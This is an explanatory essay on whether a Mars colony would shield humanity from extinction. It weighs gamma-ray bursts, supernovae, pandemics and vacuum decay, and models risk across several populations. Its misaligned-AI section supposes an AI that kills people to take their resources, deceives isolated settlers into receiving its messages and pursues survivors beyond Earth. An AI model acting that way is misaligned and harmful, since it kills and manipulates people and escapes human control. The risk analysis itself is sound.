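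Ozone losses varied by location and reached 74% at worst. By comparison, pollution has thinned the ozone layer by 3% to 5% worldwide, and by up to 70% for a few weeks at a time in the ozone hole, according to *Gamma-Ray Bursts as a Threat to Life on Earth* (2009). After the simulated burst, at least 10% of the world's ozone was missing for five to seven years, and full recovery took 10 to 12 years. Recovery is slow because the nitrogen compounds must sink into the lower atmosphere before rain can remove them.

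Ozone normally absorbs about 90% of the Sun's UVB, the ultraviolet light that does most damage to DNA. Losing half the ozone roughly triples the UVB at the ground, according to an earlier paper by the same group (Thomas, Jackman and colleagues, *Terrestrial Ozone Depletion Due to a Milky Way Gamma-Ray Burst*). In the longer study, damage to DNA rose to as much as 16 times the normal global average. Experiments suggest that many marine microbes die where the damage exceeds twice that average. UVB penetrates from a few metres to tens of metres into water, so it would harm the plankton at the base of the ocean's food chain.

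The nitrogen dioxide would also turn the upper air slightly brown. Melott, Thomas and colleagues estimate in *Climatic and Biogeochemical Effects of a Galactic Gamma-Ray Burst* that the gas would block up to a few percent of sunlight, mostly near the poles. Some of the nitrogen would fall as dilute nitric acid, in amounts similar to what lightning produces, and would probably act as fertiliser.

Later papers often report a much larger ozone loss than the simulations found. *On the role of GRBs on life extinction in the Universe* (Piran and Jimenez, 2014) gives 91% for a burst of 100 kilojoules per square metre, and *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (Sade, Tsarfati and Birnholtz, 2026) gives more than 90% for the whole ozone column. But in the original study, 91% is the loss at a single altitude, 32 km, one month after the burst. The loss averaged over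 the whole depth of the atmosphere and the whole planet was at most 35% to 38%, which would still be a disaster but would leave much more protection for people and crops.

The simulations left out the chlorine that industry has added to the air, and they did not let the upper atmosphere cool as its ozone disappeared. When Thomas and his co-authors lowered all temperatures by 10 °C as a test, the worst local ozone losses changed by only two or three percentage points. Varying the burst's duration from one second to 1,000 seconds also made no significant difference, so the total energy mattered far more than how quickly it arrived.

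### The late Ordovician extinction

About 445 million years ago, at the end of the Ordovician period, one of the five largest mass extinctions killed a large share of marine species. Melott and Thomas proposed that a gamma-ray burst started it. In their simulations, the lasting ultraviolet damage was always greatest at low and middle latitudes. That would fit the Ordovician extinction, which seems to be the only mass extinction after which life recovered mainly from high-latitude survivors. An ice age accompanied the extinction, and a burst might have helped to start it by dimming sunlight for a few years.

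The timing is a problem for this idea. The species died in two waves, hundreds of thousands of years apart, one as the ice spread and another as it melted, whereas a burst's effects on the ozone layer would have lasted about a dozen years. Supporters can reply that the burst only had to trigger an ice age, which then caused most of the extinctions. But the ice has other possible causes, since the southern supercontinent Gondwana was drifting across the South Pole and carbon dioxide was probably falling. Rocks from the time also contain unusual amounts of mercury, a likely sign of huge volcanic eruptions.

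A burst would leave no crater or layer of asteroid dust, so direct evidence is hard to find. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) calls the cause of the extinction unproven, and suggests that lunar soil could eventually settle the question because it keeps a long record of radiation. Astronauts collecting old lunar soil might therefore do more to test the idea than further simulations.

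Spinelli, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2020) say in *The best place and time to live in the Milky Way* that they confirm the hypothesis of an Ordovician burst. They calculate that Earth probably received one or two harmful bursts in the past 500 million years. That makes a burst in the Ordovician plausible, but it isn't evidence that one happened then.

### How often such bursts strike

Nobody has seen a long burst in the Milky Way, so astronomers use bursts in other galaxies to estimate the danger. Long bursts usually occur in small galaxies whose stars contain little of the elements heavier than helium. The Milky Way is large and rich in these elements, so Piran and Jimenez reduced its expected rate of long bursts to a tenth. They still found a 50% chance that at least one long burst had struck Earth with 100 kilojoules per square metre or more in the past 500 million years. Without the reduction,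 the chance was 90%. For short bursts, which are weaker, it was 2%.

The table combines their estimates for long bursts with the ozone losses Thomas and his co-authors found for a March burst above the equator.

| Fluence (kilojoules per square metre) | Distance of a standard burst | Ozone lost worldwide | Greatest local loss | Chance of at least one in 500 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21,000 light-years | about 16% | about 28% | 95% |
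| 100 | 6,500 light-years | about 35% | 55% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 light-years | about 65% | about 80% | 4% |

The last row is the least reliable, because the atmospheric model was not designed for so strong a burst. Even so, a hundredfold increase in fluence raises worldwide ozone loss only about fourfold, because the amount of ozone is limited and because a thinner upper layer lets ultraviolet light reach lower air, where it makes some new ozone.

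Other estimates differ mainly over how much less common bursts are in galaxies like ours than elsewhere. Spinelli and her co-authors tracked the Milky Way's stars and heavy elements over time and estimated about 1.3 harmful events in the past 500 million years at the Sun's position, nearly all of them long bursts. *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy* (2016) compares two models. In one, long bursts form only from stars poor in heavy elements, so most of the recent ones would have been in the galaxy's outskirts, and they would pose no significant danger to life in the Milky Way today. The danger also changes as the solar system moves. *Long-Term Prospects* (2016) links it to places where stars form quickly, such as the galaxy's spiral arms.

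If a harmful burst occurs once every 500 million years, the chance of one in a given century is about 1 in 5 million, and most harmful bursts would probably not end humanity. Based on the asteroid figure Ćirković uses, the chance of an impact ending humanity is about 1 in 1 million per century.

### The record burst of 2022

The brightest gamma-ray burst ever recorded, GRB 221009A, reached the solar system on 9 October 2022 from a galaxy about two billion light-years away. Burns, Svinkin and colleagues (2023), in *GRB 221009A, The BOAT* (short for "brightest of all time"), found that its fluence was about 46 times that of the next brightest burst in half a century of observations. They estimated that a burst this bright reaches Earth about once in 10,000 years.

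It still delivered only about 0.0002 joules per square metre to Earth, roughly 500 million times too little to threaten the ozone layer. Its radiation did affect the air slightly, knocking electrons off atoms 60 to 100 km above northern Europe. In *A Significant Sudden Ionospheric Disturbance associated with Gamma-Ray Burst GRB 221009A*, Hayes and Gallagher (2022) describe detecting this disturbance with low-frequency radio waves.

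Another team claimed in 2023 that the burst also disturbed electric fields about 500 km up. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessment of Ionospheric Responses to GRB 221009A*, found ordinary explanations for that team's evidence. The satellite's electric-field signal recurred on every orbit, probably because of changing sunlight on its sensors. Electric currents above the equator had become unusual hours before the burst, and the disturbance peaked 12 minutes before the burst arrived. The reassessment did not retest the low-frequency radio result, which concerns a much lower layer of air.

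GRB 221009A may also mean that dangerous bursts are more common than astronomers thought. An event expected once in 10,000 years would be very unlikely to appear in the roughly 50 years that astronomers have been watching. Finke and Razzaque suggest that the burst belongs to a separate group with very narrow jets, about 0.8° from centre to edge. If so, bursts this bright could reach Earth about once in 200 years.

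A burst like it within about 100,000 light-years, a range that includes most of the Milky Way, could deliver 100 kilojoules per square metre if it pointed at Earth. A simple version of Finke and Razzaque's calculation gives one such event per 100 million years, and a more detailed version gives one per 520 million. Both estimates depend heavily on a single burst, and Finke and Razzaque expect that testing the idea would take at least another century of observations. Even the higher rate implies a chance of only about one in a million per century.

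### Why distance in the solar system does not help

The width of a beam at distance L is about

w = 2 × L × tan θ

At a distance of 6,500 light-years, a typical jet would be nearly 1,400 light-years wide. Even a jet as narrow as the one Finke and Razzaque assign to GRB 221009A would be about 180 light-years wide, or roughly 190,000 times the width of Neptune's orbit. If a typical burst hits Earth, the chance that the edge of its beam falls between Earth and Mars is less than one in ten million. Settlements around the nearest stars would usually be inside the same beam.

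Mars's distance from Earth would not protect colonists from a burst. The two planets are never more than 22 light-minutes apart, which would change the fluence by at most about one part in 80 million and the arrival time by at most 22 minutes. People on the planet struck first could not warn the other, because a radio message travels no faster than gamma rays and would arrive no earlier than the burst.

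The harmless burst GRB 221009A swept through the solar system, according to NASA. Instruments detected it near Earth and aboard MAVEN, a spacecraft orbiting Mars. Burns and his co-authors also report that Voyager 1, far beyond Neptune, detected it the previous day.

### What the flash would do to a colony

A colony on the Moon or Mars would escape the ozone loss that makes gamma-ray bursts so dangerous on Earth. The Moon has no ozone layer and Mars has hardly any ozone, so the Sun's ultraviolet light already makes their surfaces hostile, and colonists would have to live and grow food behind walls, glass or soil even without a burst. But without a thick atmosphere, they would face the gamma rays themselves, which Earth's air would stop.

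The dose to a person in the open is the fluence multiplied by the share of it that each kilogram of the body absorbs. For human tissue and typical burst energies, that factor is about 0.003 square metres per kilogram:

100,000 J/m² × 0.003 m²/kg = 300 J/kg = 300 gray

A gray is one joule of absorbed radiation per kilogram, and a dose of 4 or 5 gray kills about half the people who receive it without treatment. An average long burst lasts about a minute, and if the radiation arrived evenly, someone outside on the Moon would absorb a deadly dose in the first second. Mars's thin air might cut the total dose by half or more, but the rest would still be many times a fatal dose.

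People under a thick cover would be safe. Gamma rays that pass through a mass x of rock per square metre without hitting anything make up a fraction

e^(−μ × x)

of those that arrive, where μ measures how strongly the rock stops them. The soil that a colony would need against everyday cosmic rays weighs 6.3 tonnes per square metre. For very penetrating gamma rays of 10 million electronvolts, μ is about 0.0022 square metres per kilogram, so the fraction is e^(−13.9), or about one in a million. Scattered radiation might raise the dose roughly tenfold. Even if the whole burst consisted of gamma rays this energetic, people indoors would receive only a few thousandths of a gray, less than they would get from cosmic rays in a year.

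Under one metre of loose soil, the dose would be roughly one gray, enough to make some people ill. Two metres would reduce it to a few hundredths of a gray. A crew that accepted more cosmic radiation to save on digging could therefore suffer badly.

Gamma-ray bursts are so short that each would hit only about half of a planet, and the planet would shield everyone on the other side. Sade and his co-authors calculate that even a four-hour burst, one of the longest known, would reach only 67% of Earth's surface. Mars rotates at nearly the same rate, so two settlements on opposite sides of it would almost never both receive the full burst.

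The most obvious victims would be people working outside. Turyshev's radiation limit for colonists allows about 272 hours outside a year, so in a settlement of 1,000, about 30 people would be outside on average. All of them could die if the burst came from above the horizon. The rest of the settlement would survive, although losing 30 engineers and drivers at once could leave it short of essential skills. A colony would be safer if it rotated outside work so that no skill depended on a few people who were often outside together.

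Surface greenhouses are a greater weakness. A dose of 300 gray would kill most growing crops, and a glass or plastic roof would hardly reduce the dose. Crops grown under lamps in soil-covered rooms would survive, as would seeds stored underground. A colony that relied on sunlit greenhouses would need enough stored food to last until the next harvest, probably several months, and would have to replant everything at once.

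Damage to electronics could cause the longest-lasting problems. Commercial chips often fail after between 50 and a few hundred gray, while chips built for high radiation can withstand 1,000 gray or more. Rovers, solar plants, cooling systems and communication satellites might therefore stop working at the same time, even if everyone indoors was unharmed. A settlement that could not make chips could survive the flash and then gradually break down for lack of spare parts. Storing spare control units underground would be a cheap precaution.

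The radiation would leave little lasting radioactivity, so colonists could start repairs soon after the burst. An afterglow of X-rays usually follows, and Thomas and his co-authors say it could carry nearly as much energy as the burst, spread over several days. Most of those X-rays would be too weak to get through a spacesuit.

An outpost that still needed cargo from Earth would probably keep receiving it. Earth would lose many satellites, but the atmosphere would protect its rockets, factories and computers, which would not be safe in a nuclear war.

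### Would anyone survive on Earth?

Sade and his co-authors expect a burst of 100 kilojoules per square metre to cause a mass extinction comparable to the five largest in the fossil record. They argue that life that is underground, in deep water or active mainly at night would survive. Our ancestors were in one of those groups for most of the past 540 million years, since mammals were mostly nocturnal during the age of the dinosaurs.

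People could copy them by wearing covering clothes, working outdoors in the early morning and evening, and staying behind ordinary window glass at midday, since it blocks nearly all UVB. If a loss of half the ozone triples UVB, a 35% loss would roughly double it. In summer, that would give northern Europe about as much UVB as the tropics receive now. The tropics would receive more than anywhere people farm today, except perhaps the highest mountains, and skin cancer and eye damage would rise sharply everywhere.

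Food is the more serious problem. Thomas and his co-authors calculated damage to DNA but not to harvests, so any estimate of famine is a guess. Fisheries would suffer if plankton died, and crops sensitive to ultraviolet light would yield less. But sunlight would fall by only a few percent, and the growing season would mostly remain. Harvests fell far more in the worst nuclear winter that Xia and her co-authors modeled, and about a billion people still survived.

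Farmers could also grow food under glass or plastic that blocks UVB. The world already has more than a million hectares of greenhouses. If each person needed 500 square metres, ten times the area per person in Turyshev's lamp-lit farms, a million hectares could feed 20 million people. Building more greenhouses on Earth would be far easier than building pressurised ones on Mars.

The damage might also be uneven. In the simulations, a burst above one of the poles did most of its damage in that hemisphere, because little air crosses the equator at those heights. People in the other hemisphere could go on farming almost normally and send food or seeds to the damaged one.

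A burst of this size therefore seems very unlikely to kill everyone on Earth. One ten times stronger would be much worse, but window glass and greenhouses would still protect people and crops, and by Piran and Jimenez's figures the chance of such a burst in any century is less than 1 in 100 million. Extinction would probably require the burst to cause a collapse that people never recovered from.

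Suppose that a harmful burst has a 1 in 5 million chance of striking in a century, that it has a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity on Earth, and that a self-sustaining colony has a 90% chance of surviving it. The colony would then lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 550 million per century, roughly 100,000 times less than in the nuclear war illustration. The danger is greater over longer periods, and Piran and Jimenez give a 60% chance of at least one such burst in a billion years. Colonists would still get most of their protection from living under soil, and people on Earth could get the same protection by living underground.

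## Which other catastrophes would reach a colony

Soil cover would probably save most colonists from a gamma-ray burst, and many people on Earth would survive one too. The same three questions apply to each remaining danger: would it kill everyone on Earth, would it reach the colony, and could the colony then survive without Earth? The table is for a self-sustaining colony on Mars, so the third answer is yes unless the danger does lasting damage there.

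| Danger | Would it kill everyone on Earth? | Would it reach the colony? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 10 km wide | Probably not | No | Some people with stored food would probably outlast the dark years |
| Asteroid or comet about 100 km wide | Almost certainly | No | The heat would kill people even in shelters |
| Supervolcano | Very unlikely | No | People with stone tools lived through one |
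| Extreme climate change | Very unlikely | No | Parts of Earth would stay far easier to live in than Mars |
| Natural pandemic | Very unlikely | Probably not | Most infected passengers would fall ill during the flight |
| Engineered pandemic | Possibly | Only if someone took it or made it there | An attacker would have to infect each settlement separately |
| Nearby supernova | Very unlikely | Yes, but colonists could survive | The main harm on Earth is ozone loss, and soil protects colonists |
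| Misaligned AI | Possibly | Probably | A system able to find everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars |
| Vacuum decay | Yes | Yes | It would destroy all matter at nearly the speed of light |
| Nuclear war | Unlikely | No | Soot and fallout stay on Earth, and remote countries could still grow food |
| Antimatter weapons | Only in a deliberate campaign | Probably, in such a campaign | Whoever wanted everyone dead would attack the colony too |
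| Gamma-ray burst | Very unlikely | Yes, but colonists could survive | The beam is wider than the solar system, but soil stops it |

### Impacts, eruptions and extreme heat

An impact would have to be much larger than the one that killed the dinosaurs before humanity needed a colony to survive it. If a 10 km asteroid hits Earth about every 100 million years, Turchin and Green's rule that bodies ten times as wide are 30 times rarer implies a 100 km impact about every 3 billion years. Ganymed, the largest known near-Earth asteroid, is less than 40 km wide, although a few comets are bigger.

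A supervolcano would cool Earth for several years, much as a nuclear winter would, though droplets of sulphuric acid rather than soot would block the sunlight. The largest eruption of the past two million years was at Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Humans survived it, which does not prove that they would survive another eruption of that size, but the population is now thousands of times larger and stores grain.

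Supporters of a Mars colony are wrong to count almost any warming that people could cause among the dangers it would guard against. A world ten degrees hotter would be a catastrophe for billions, but its polar coasts would still have air, water and soil. The exception is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming evaporates water, the vapour traps more heat, and this continues until the oceans boil. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has judged that human activity has virtually no chance of starting one.

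### Nearby supernovae

A supernova, or exploding star, sends radiation in all directions, so unlike a gamma-ray burst it does not need to point at Earth, but it has to be far closer to do the same harm. The astrophysicist Neil Gehrels and his colleagues calculated in 2003 that a star would have to explode within about 26 light-years to double the harmful ultraviolet light at the ground. They expected this about 1.5 times in a billion years, or about a 1 in 7 million chance per century. Our ancestors lived through a supernova a few hundred light-years away two to three million years ago, which we know about from deposits of iron-60, a radioactive form of iron that exploding stars make.

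Mars and Earth would receive almost the same radiation from a supernova, differing by only a few parts in a million. A Martian colony would have no ozone layer to lose, but cosmic rays would be a bigger problem than after a gamma-ray burst. They arrive after the light because magnetic fields bend their paths, and the bombardment could go on for thousands of years. If it multiplied the normal dose by ten, colonists under soil that normally held them to 10 millisieverts a year would receive 100. A working colony could pile on the extra soil needed for protection.

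### Disease and the long voyage

A disease like measles or influenza would probably die out on the way to Mars but could reach the Moon. Ships take about six months to reach Mars and can leave only every 26 months, while the Moon is two days away, according to Fortune (2026). If one of 100 passengers to Mars boarded with a disease as contagious as measles, each patient would infect ten or more others, and each round of infection would take about 12 days. Nearly everyone would catch it within a few weeks and would have recovered or died within two months. Influenza takes about three days per round, so to last the trip it would have to pass through some 60 rounds without running out of people to infect. On a flight to the Moon, an infected person could land before feeling ill.

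Ocean voyages offer some evidence of how well distance protects against disease. In *Transoceanic pathogen transfer in the age of sail and steam*, Blackmore and Lloyd-Smith (2024) modelled how easily ships carried diseases across oceans before the 20th century. They concluded that the spread of diseases around the world after Columbus was neither rapid nor inevitable. Steamships made this spread more likely, as did frequent voyages with many people aboard. A colony that grew quickly would need such voyages, so its natural quarantine would weaken as traffic increased.

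Some infections can go unnoticed for longer than a voyage to Mars takes. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981, and people with untreated HIV typically go about ten years without serious illness. With a disease like that, four fleets could reach Mars before the first passengers fell ill. Screening would not help against a microbe that nobody had identified. Crews cannot be sterilised, as *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (2026) points out, so they will bring Earth's microbes with them.

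A disease that got into a colony would spread fast. *Methodology of Epidemic Risk Analysis in the Naval Military* describes how Covid-19 infected a large proportion of the crew of the French aircraft carrier *Charles de Gaulle*, helped by crowding and shared ventilation. A sealed habitat would also be crowded and have shared ventilation. But ordinary microbes cannot tolerate the low pressure and cold outside, so an infection could pass between settlements only with people or cargo. Several settlements with separate air supplies would therefore be much safer than one.

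Colonists on Mars would usually know that a ship was infected months before it arrived. They would then have to keep its passengers in a separate building or refuse to let them land. Some people on Earth are already at least as isolated. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, drive visitors away, and India forbids anyone to land there, whereas ships will visit a Mars colony regularly. But a boat can reach the island in hours, carrying an infected passenger who still feels well.

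Engineered diseases are more dangerous than natural ones because someone might deliberately infect the colony. An attacker would have to get the microbe into every settlement at about the same time, before the first one raised the alarm. Launch windows make this easier, since ships for all the settlements would travel together. An attacker with an accomplice on Mars might not need a ship. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters, or 7.5 kilobytes of data, so an accomplice with the right laboratory equipment could build the virus from a radio message. Colonists could lower this risk by controlling who could use such equipment. Few attackers would have the patience for any of this, so a colony would still survive most engineered pandemics.

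### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the fear is that a very capable one could kill people who stood in its way or whose resources it wanted. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that settling other planets would protect humanity from disasters that strike each planet independently. But he thinks many dangers, including disease, war and tyranny, are correlated, meaning that if one planet suffers, the others are more likely to suffer too. He calls unaligned AI and the collapse of the vacuum "almost completely correlated". On his view, a colony would therefore offer little protection from AI, which he considers the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe this century.

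Rendall expects some settlements to cut contact with Earth, and he doubts that an AI catastrophe would reach them. A harmful program sent by radio does nothing unless somebody receives and runs it, and an isolated settlement might use its own advanced AI to block messages. He admits that some messages would get through, just as people in totalitarian states managed to listen to foreign radio, and that a superintelligent system might be very good at tricking settlers into tuning in.

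The commenter who warned of killer probes thought that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could also send probes after settlers. Rendall replied that the AI would need strange motives to hunt down people who bothered nobody. The commenter answered that the same question about motives arises on Earth, where the people of North Sentinel threaten no AI. If an AI killed them anyway, perhaps to use every available resource for its computers, it would have the same reason to go to Pluto.

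The commenter's argument is stronger, because a colony matters only if everyone on Earth has died. An AI that killed billions by accident, or in a fight over power stations, might ignore Mars, but it would probably leave some people alive on Earth too. Rendall's settlements would outlive everyone on Earth mainly in the narrower case where the AI killed everyone there but could not leave. For example, it might release an engineered disease and then break down because nobody maintained its power supply.

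*Why Humanity’s Slow Space Progress Lags AI*, a journal paper reposted on HackerNoon, argues more hopefully that a species on several planets could learn from each planet's separate experience and avoid a single point of failure. That would help if AI went wrong on Earth slowly enough for colonists to shut down their own systems. The advantage would be much smaller if both planets ran the same software, which is likely because a colony short of workers would rely heavily on AI and would at first import it.

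Timing may matter more than any of this. Turyshev writes the protection from a colony that is still under construction as

Δp = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) × q(t) dt

Here f(t) is the chance per year that everyone on Earth dies at time t, and q(t) is the chance that the colony survives if that happens. Until the colony can live without Earth, q is zero. If the danger from AI is concentrated in the next few decades, a colony that becomes independent in 2100 will be too late to reduce it.

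### What Musk has said about AI and Mars

Musk has known about this objection for years. According to his biographer Isaacson (2023), Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, at a conference in 2012. During a later tour of SpaceX, Musk said that Mars would be an escape from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them. According to Gizmodo's retelling of a *New York Times* report, Musk was speechless, and he invested in DeepMind soon afterwards.

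In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Elon Musk why, if AI was the main risk, the danger would not follow people to Mars, since Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI, would be on the ship. Musk answered, "I'm not sure AI is the main risk I'm worried about." He said that what mattered was for intelligence and consciousness to continue, and that most future intelligence would be AI, though he also wanted people to be "along for the ride". By that standard, a Mars inhabited only by machines would be a partial success, even though humans would be extinct.

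He added that it would be foolish to expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent, and hoped that an AI with the right values would keep humanity because people are more interesting than rocks. On that view, the safety of Martians depends on the AI's values and hardly at all on their distance from Earth. He also guessed that AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years. He estimates that a self-sustaining city on Mars will take more than twenty years, so by his forecasts the danger from AI would come first.

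That July Musk returned to the subject on X, where he wrote that he had always known that "dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars", according to Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026). It also describes his view that the difficulty of the journey reduces those dangers. Musk mentions neither pandemics nor AI in the quoted words. Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, added those examples in its own commentary, so they are weak evidence that Musk thinks Mars would be safe from a rogue AI. In December he again named uncontrolled AI as a threat to civilisation, as a reason to store knowledge on other worlds. His emphasis keeps changing, but he does not answer Hassabis in any of these statements.

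### Vacuum decay and other physics disasters

Physicists think empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a tiny region could drop into a lower state by chance. The energy released would push the region's edge outwards at almost the speed of light, and atoms could not exist inside the region. The edge would arrive without warning, reaching Mars within minutes of reaching Earth, and the nearest star about four years later.

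Calculations based on the measured masses of fundamental particles suggest that the expected wait for such an event is immensely longer than the age of the universe. Some people have worried that a particle accelerator might trigger one, and the usual reply is that cosmic rays have been colliding at higher energies for billions of years without doing so. This evidence is flawed because people can exist only where no such disaster has happened. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom avoided this problem in 2005 by using the date of Earth's formation. If these disasters were common, most planets with observers would have formed early in the universe's history, before one struck. Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated with 99.9% confidence that such events happen less than once in a billion years.

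Whether a colony would survive an accident that destroyed only Earth, such as a tiny black hole swallowing the planet, depends on how much energy escaped. If 1% of Earth's mass turned into radiation, Mars would receive about 8 × 10¹⁵ joules per square metre at its average distance. That is about 80 billion times the fluence of the gamma-ray burst that Thomas and his co-authors simulated, and no amount of soil would protect the colony. Here too the evidence is reassuring, since cosmic rays have struck the Moon for more than four billion years without destroying it.

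### Why a colony mostly escapes dangers that people on Earth would survive

Asteroid dust, volcanic haze and soot harm people by disrupting the weather and damaging harvests. The harm varies by region, and Earth's billions of people live in very different places, some with large stores of food, so some people would probably survive. To kill the last few thousand, a danger usually has to seek them out or replicate until it reaches them. A danger that can do either has a fair chance of reaching Mars too.

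This makes a colony less useful than its ability to survive most disasters would suggest. For illustration, suppose that in a century there is a 10% chance of a global catastrophe that is not aimed at survivors, such as a nuclear war or a huge eruption, and that 1 in 1,000 of these kills everyone on Earth. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does pursue survivors, such as a hostile AI, and that half of these kill everyone on Earth. The second kind would then cause 98% of extinctions on Earth. If the colony survives 90% of the extinctions caused by the first kind and 10% of those caused by the second, its chance of surviving when everyone on Earth dies is only about 12%.

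Some catastrophes might not reach a colony. A 100-kilometre comet or a runaway greenhouse effect could kill everyone on Earth and leave Mars unharmed, but both are very unlikely this century. Mirror bacteria that escaped from a laboratory could be a danger sooner, as could self-copying machines, if anyone ever builds them. Either might spread through Earth's soil and destroy crops and people without anyone intending it, but neither could reach Mars on its own. A colony would escape them only if people noticed the problem before the next ships left.

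## How far several populations would lower the risk of extinction

Many of the disasters that could kill everyone on Earth could also reach Mars, but a colony that survived only some of them would still make extinction less likely. How much less depends mainly on when the colony becomes independent and how much of the danger it shares with Earth.

### One colony

Turyshev gives an example of how delay reduces a colony's benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that everyone on Earth dies in the coming century, spread evenly over the years, and an independent colony would survive such a catastrophe 90% of the time. A colony that was independent from the first day would lower the risk of extinction by 0.90 percentage points. If independence took 30 years, about 0.3 points of the risk would come before the colony was ready, so the colony would lower the risk by only 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63 points. With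 a 60-year delay, the reduction would be 0.36 points.

Even a colony that lowers the risk may be a worse purchase than shelters or prevention on Earth. Turyshev's condition for preferring the colony is

V × p × (q − e) + (B₁ − B₂) > C₁ − C₂

V is the monetary value people place on avoiding extinction, and p is the chance that everyone on Earth dies if nobody undertakes either project. q is the chance that the colony would survive if everyone on Earth died, and e is the share of the danger that the measure on Earth would remove. B₁ and B₂ are the other benefits of the colony and the measure on Earth, such as scientific discoveries, and C₁ and C₂ are their lifetime costs.

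Suppose the colony costs a thousandth of V more than shelters on Earth, the shelters would remove half the danger, and the other benefits are equal. A colony with a 90% chance of surviving is the better choice only if p is above 0.25%. At 60%, p must be above 1%. If the colony protects people no better than the shelters do, safety cannot justify paying more for it, however great the danger.

That example assumes the colony is ready at once. With a 30-year delay, its average protection over the century falls from 90% to 63%, and the threshold for p rises from 0.25% to about 0.77%. With a 45-year delay, its average protection falls just below the shelters', and the shelters are the better choice whatever p is. Over a thousand years, a 45-year delay would hardly matter, because the colony's average protection would still be 86%. People who compare the two projects over different periods can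 therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

They may also disagree about V. If V counts only the eight billion people now alive, at a million dollars each, it is $8 quadrillion, and a thousandth of that is $8 trillion. Anyone who also counts future generations will get a much larger V and, if q is greater than e, accept a much more expensive colony.

A government could pay for both shelters and a colony, but each would then reduce the risk by less than it would alone. If shelters had already cut a 1% risk to 0.5%, a colony with a 90% chance of surviving would remove at most 0.45 percentage points. It would probably remove less, because the disasters that shelters cannot withstand, such as a hostile AI, would often reach Mars too.

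### From one colony to many

Suppose that in any century a common cause has a chance c of killing every population at once, and that each population also has a separate chance p of dying in a disaster of its own. Humanity can then die out in two ways. The common cause can strike, with probability c. If it does not, which has probability 1 − c, every population can still die separately. For two populations that has probability p × p, and for n populations pⁿ. The total is

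risk of extinction = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With p at 10% and c at 1%, the results are:

| Populations | Risk from separate disasters | Total risk of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 0.99% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.099% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

The second population lowers the risk by 8.9 percentage points, the third by 0.9, and all later ones together by less than 0.1. Even a thousand populations would leave a risk of 1%. With three populations, halving the common-cause risk would lower the total to 0.6%, which adding more populations could not do.

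The 10% figure makes the pattern easy to see, but it is far too high for Earth. If each population had a separate risk of 0.1%, and the common-cause risk stayed at 1%, a second population would lower the total only from 1.1% to 1.0%. The colony's conditional survival probability would then be 9%, compared with 82% in the table's example. The colony would be safer than in that example, but its conditional survival probability would be lower because nearly all the disasters that kill everyone on Earth would be common causes.

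If the populations' separate risks differ, the formula uses their product in place of pⁿ. Even a colony with a 50% chance of dying out in any century would halve the risk of extinction from separate causes.

Whether two populations count as separate depends on the danger. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, American Samoa and the mainland United States were separate populations. For most dangers, Earth already has many separate populations, and a colony would add just one more. It would help most against dangers that would affect the whole Earth at once, such as a 100-kilometre comet.

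### How many populations would last for ever

Any fixed number of populations will eventually die out. If two populations each have an independent 10% risk of dying out per century, the chance that both die out in the same century is 1%. Over a thousand centuries this would almost certainly happen, even without a common cause. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated how quickly the number of copies must grow to avoid this. Their mathematics covers anything that can copy itself and applies equally to settlements.

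If μ is the chance that one copy dies in a given period, and N(t) is the number of copies in period t, the chance of surviving for ever is

P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

This product stays above zero as long as the separate risks, μ^N(t), add up to a finite total. Adding one copy every period is more than enough. Sandberg and Armstrong show that the number can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time, N(t) = logₐ(t), where a lies between 1 and 1/μ. The risk in period t is then

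μ^(logₐ t) = t^(logₐ μ)

Because a is smaller than 1/μ, the exponent is below −1, so the powers of t add up to a finite total.

An example shows why so few populations are enough. Suppose each population has a 10% chance of dying per century, and humanity starts with two. It adds a third for centuries 2 to 5, a fourth for centuries 6 to 25, a fifth for centuries 26 to 125, and so on. The first century carries a 1% risk of extinction, and the second stage carries 0.4%. After that, each stage lasts five times as long as the one before, but the added population cuts the risk per century to a tenth, so the risk per stage halves to 0.2%, 0.1% and so on. The total is 1.8%, which leaves a 98% chance of surviving forever. After a hundred million years, humanity would need only eleven populations. If each stage lasted more than ten times as long as the one before, the risk per stage would grow and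 extinction would eventually be certain.

Extra populations add less safety if the same disasters would destroy them. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a group in which some populations always survive or die together. If four out of eight do, the group is only as safe as five independent populations. Several settlements on Mars that bought the same machines and ran the same software might be in this position. The number of populations needed for lasting survival still grows very slowly, so partial correlation makes lasting survival harder but doesn't rule it out.

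Humanity cannot survive indefinitely if a single cause could destroy every population and never becomes less likely. If that risk stays at 1% per century, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years and a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000, however many colonies it founds. Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared dangers to matter much more than separate failures that happen to destroy every copy at once. Some shared dangers would come from the backup system itself, for example if nobody noticed that a copy had died. They suggest using several independent systems to monitor the copies, but accept that expanding the scheme beyond a certain size brings no further gain.

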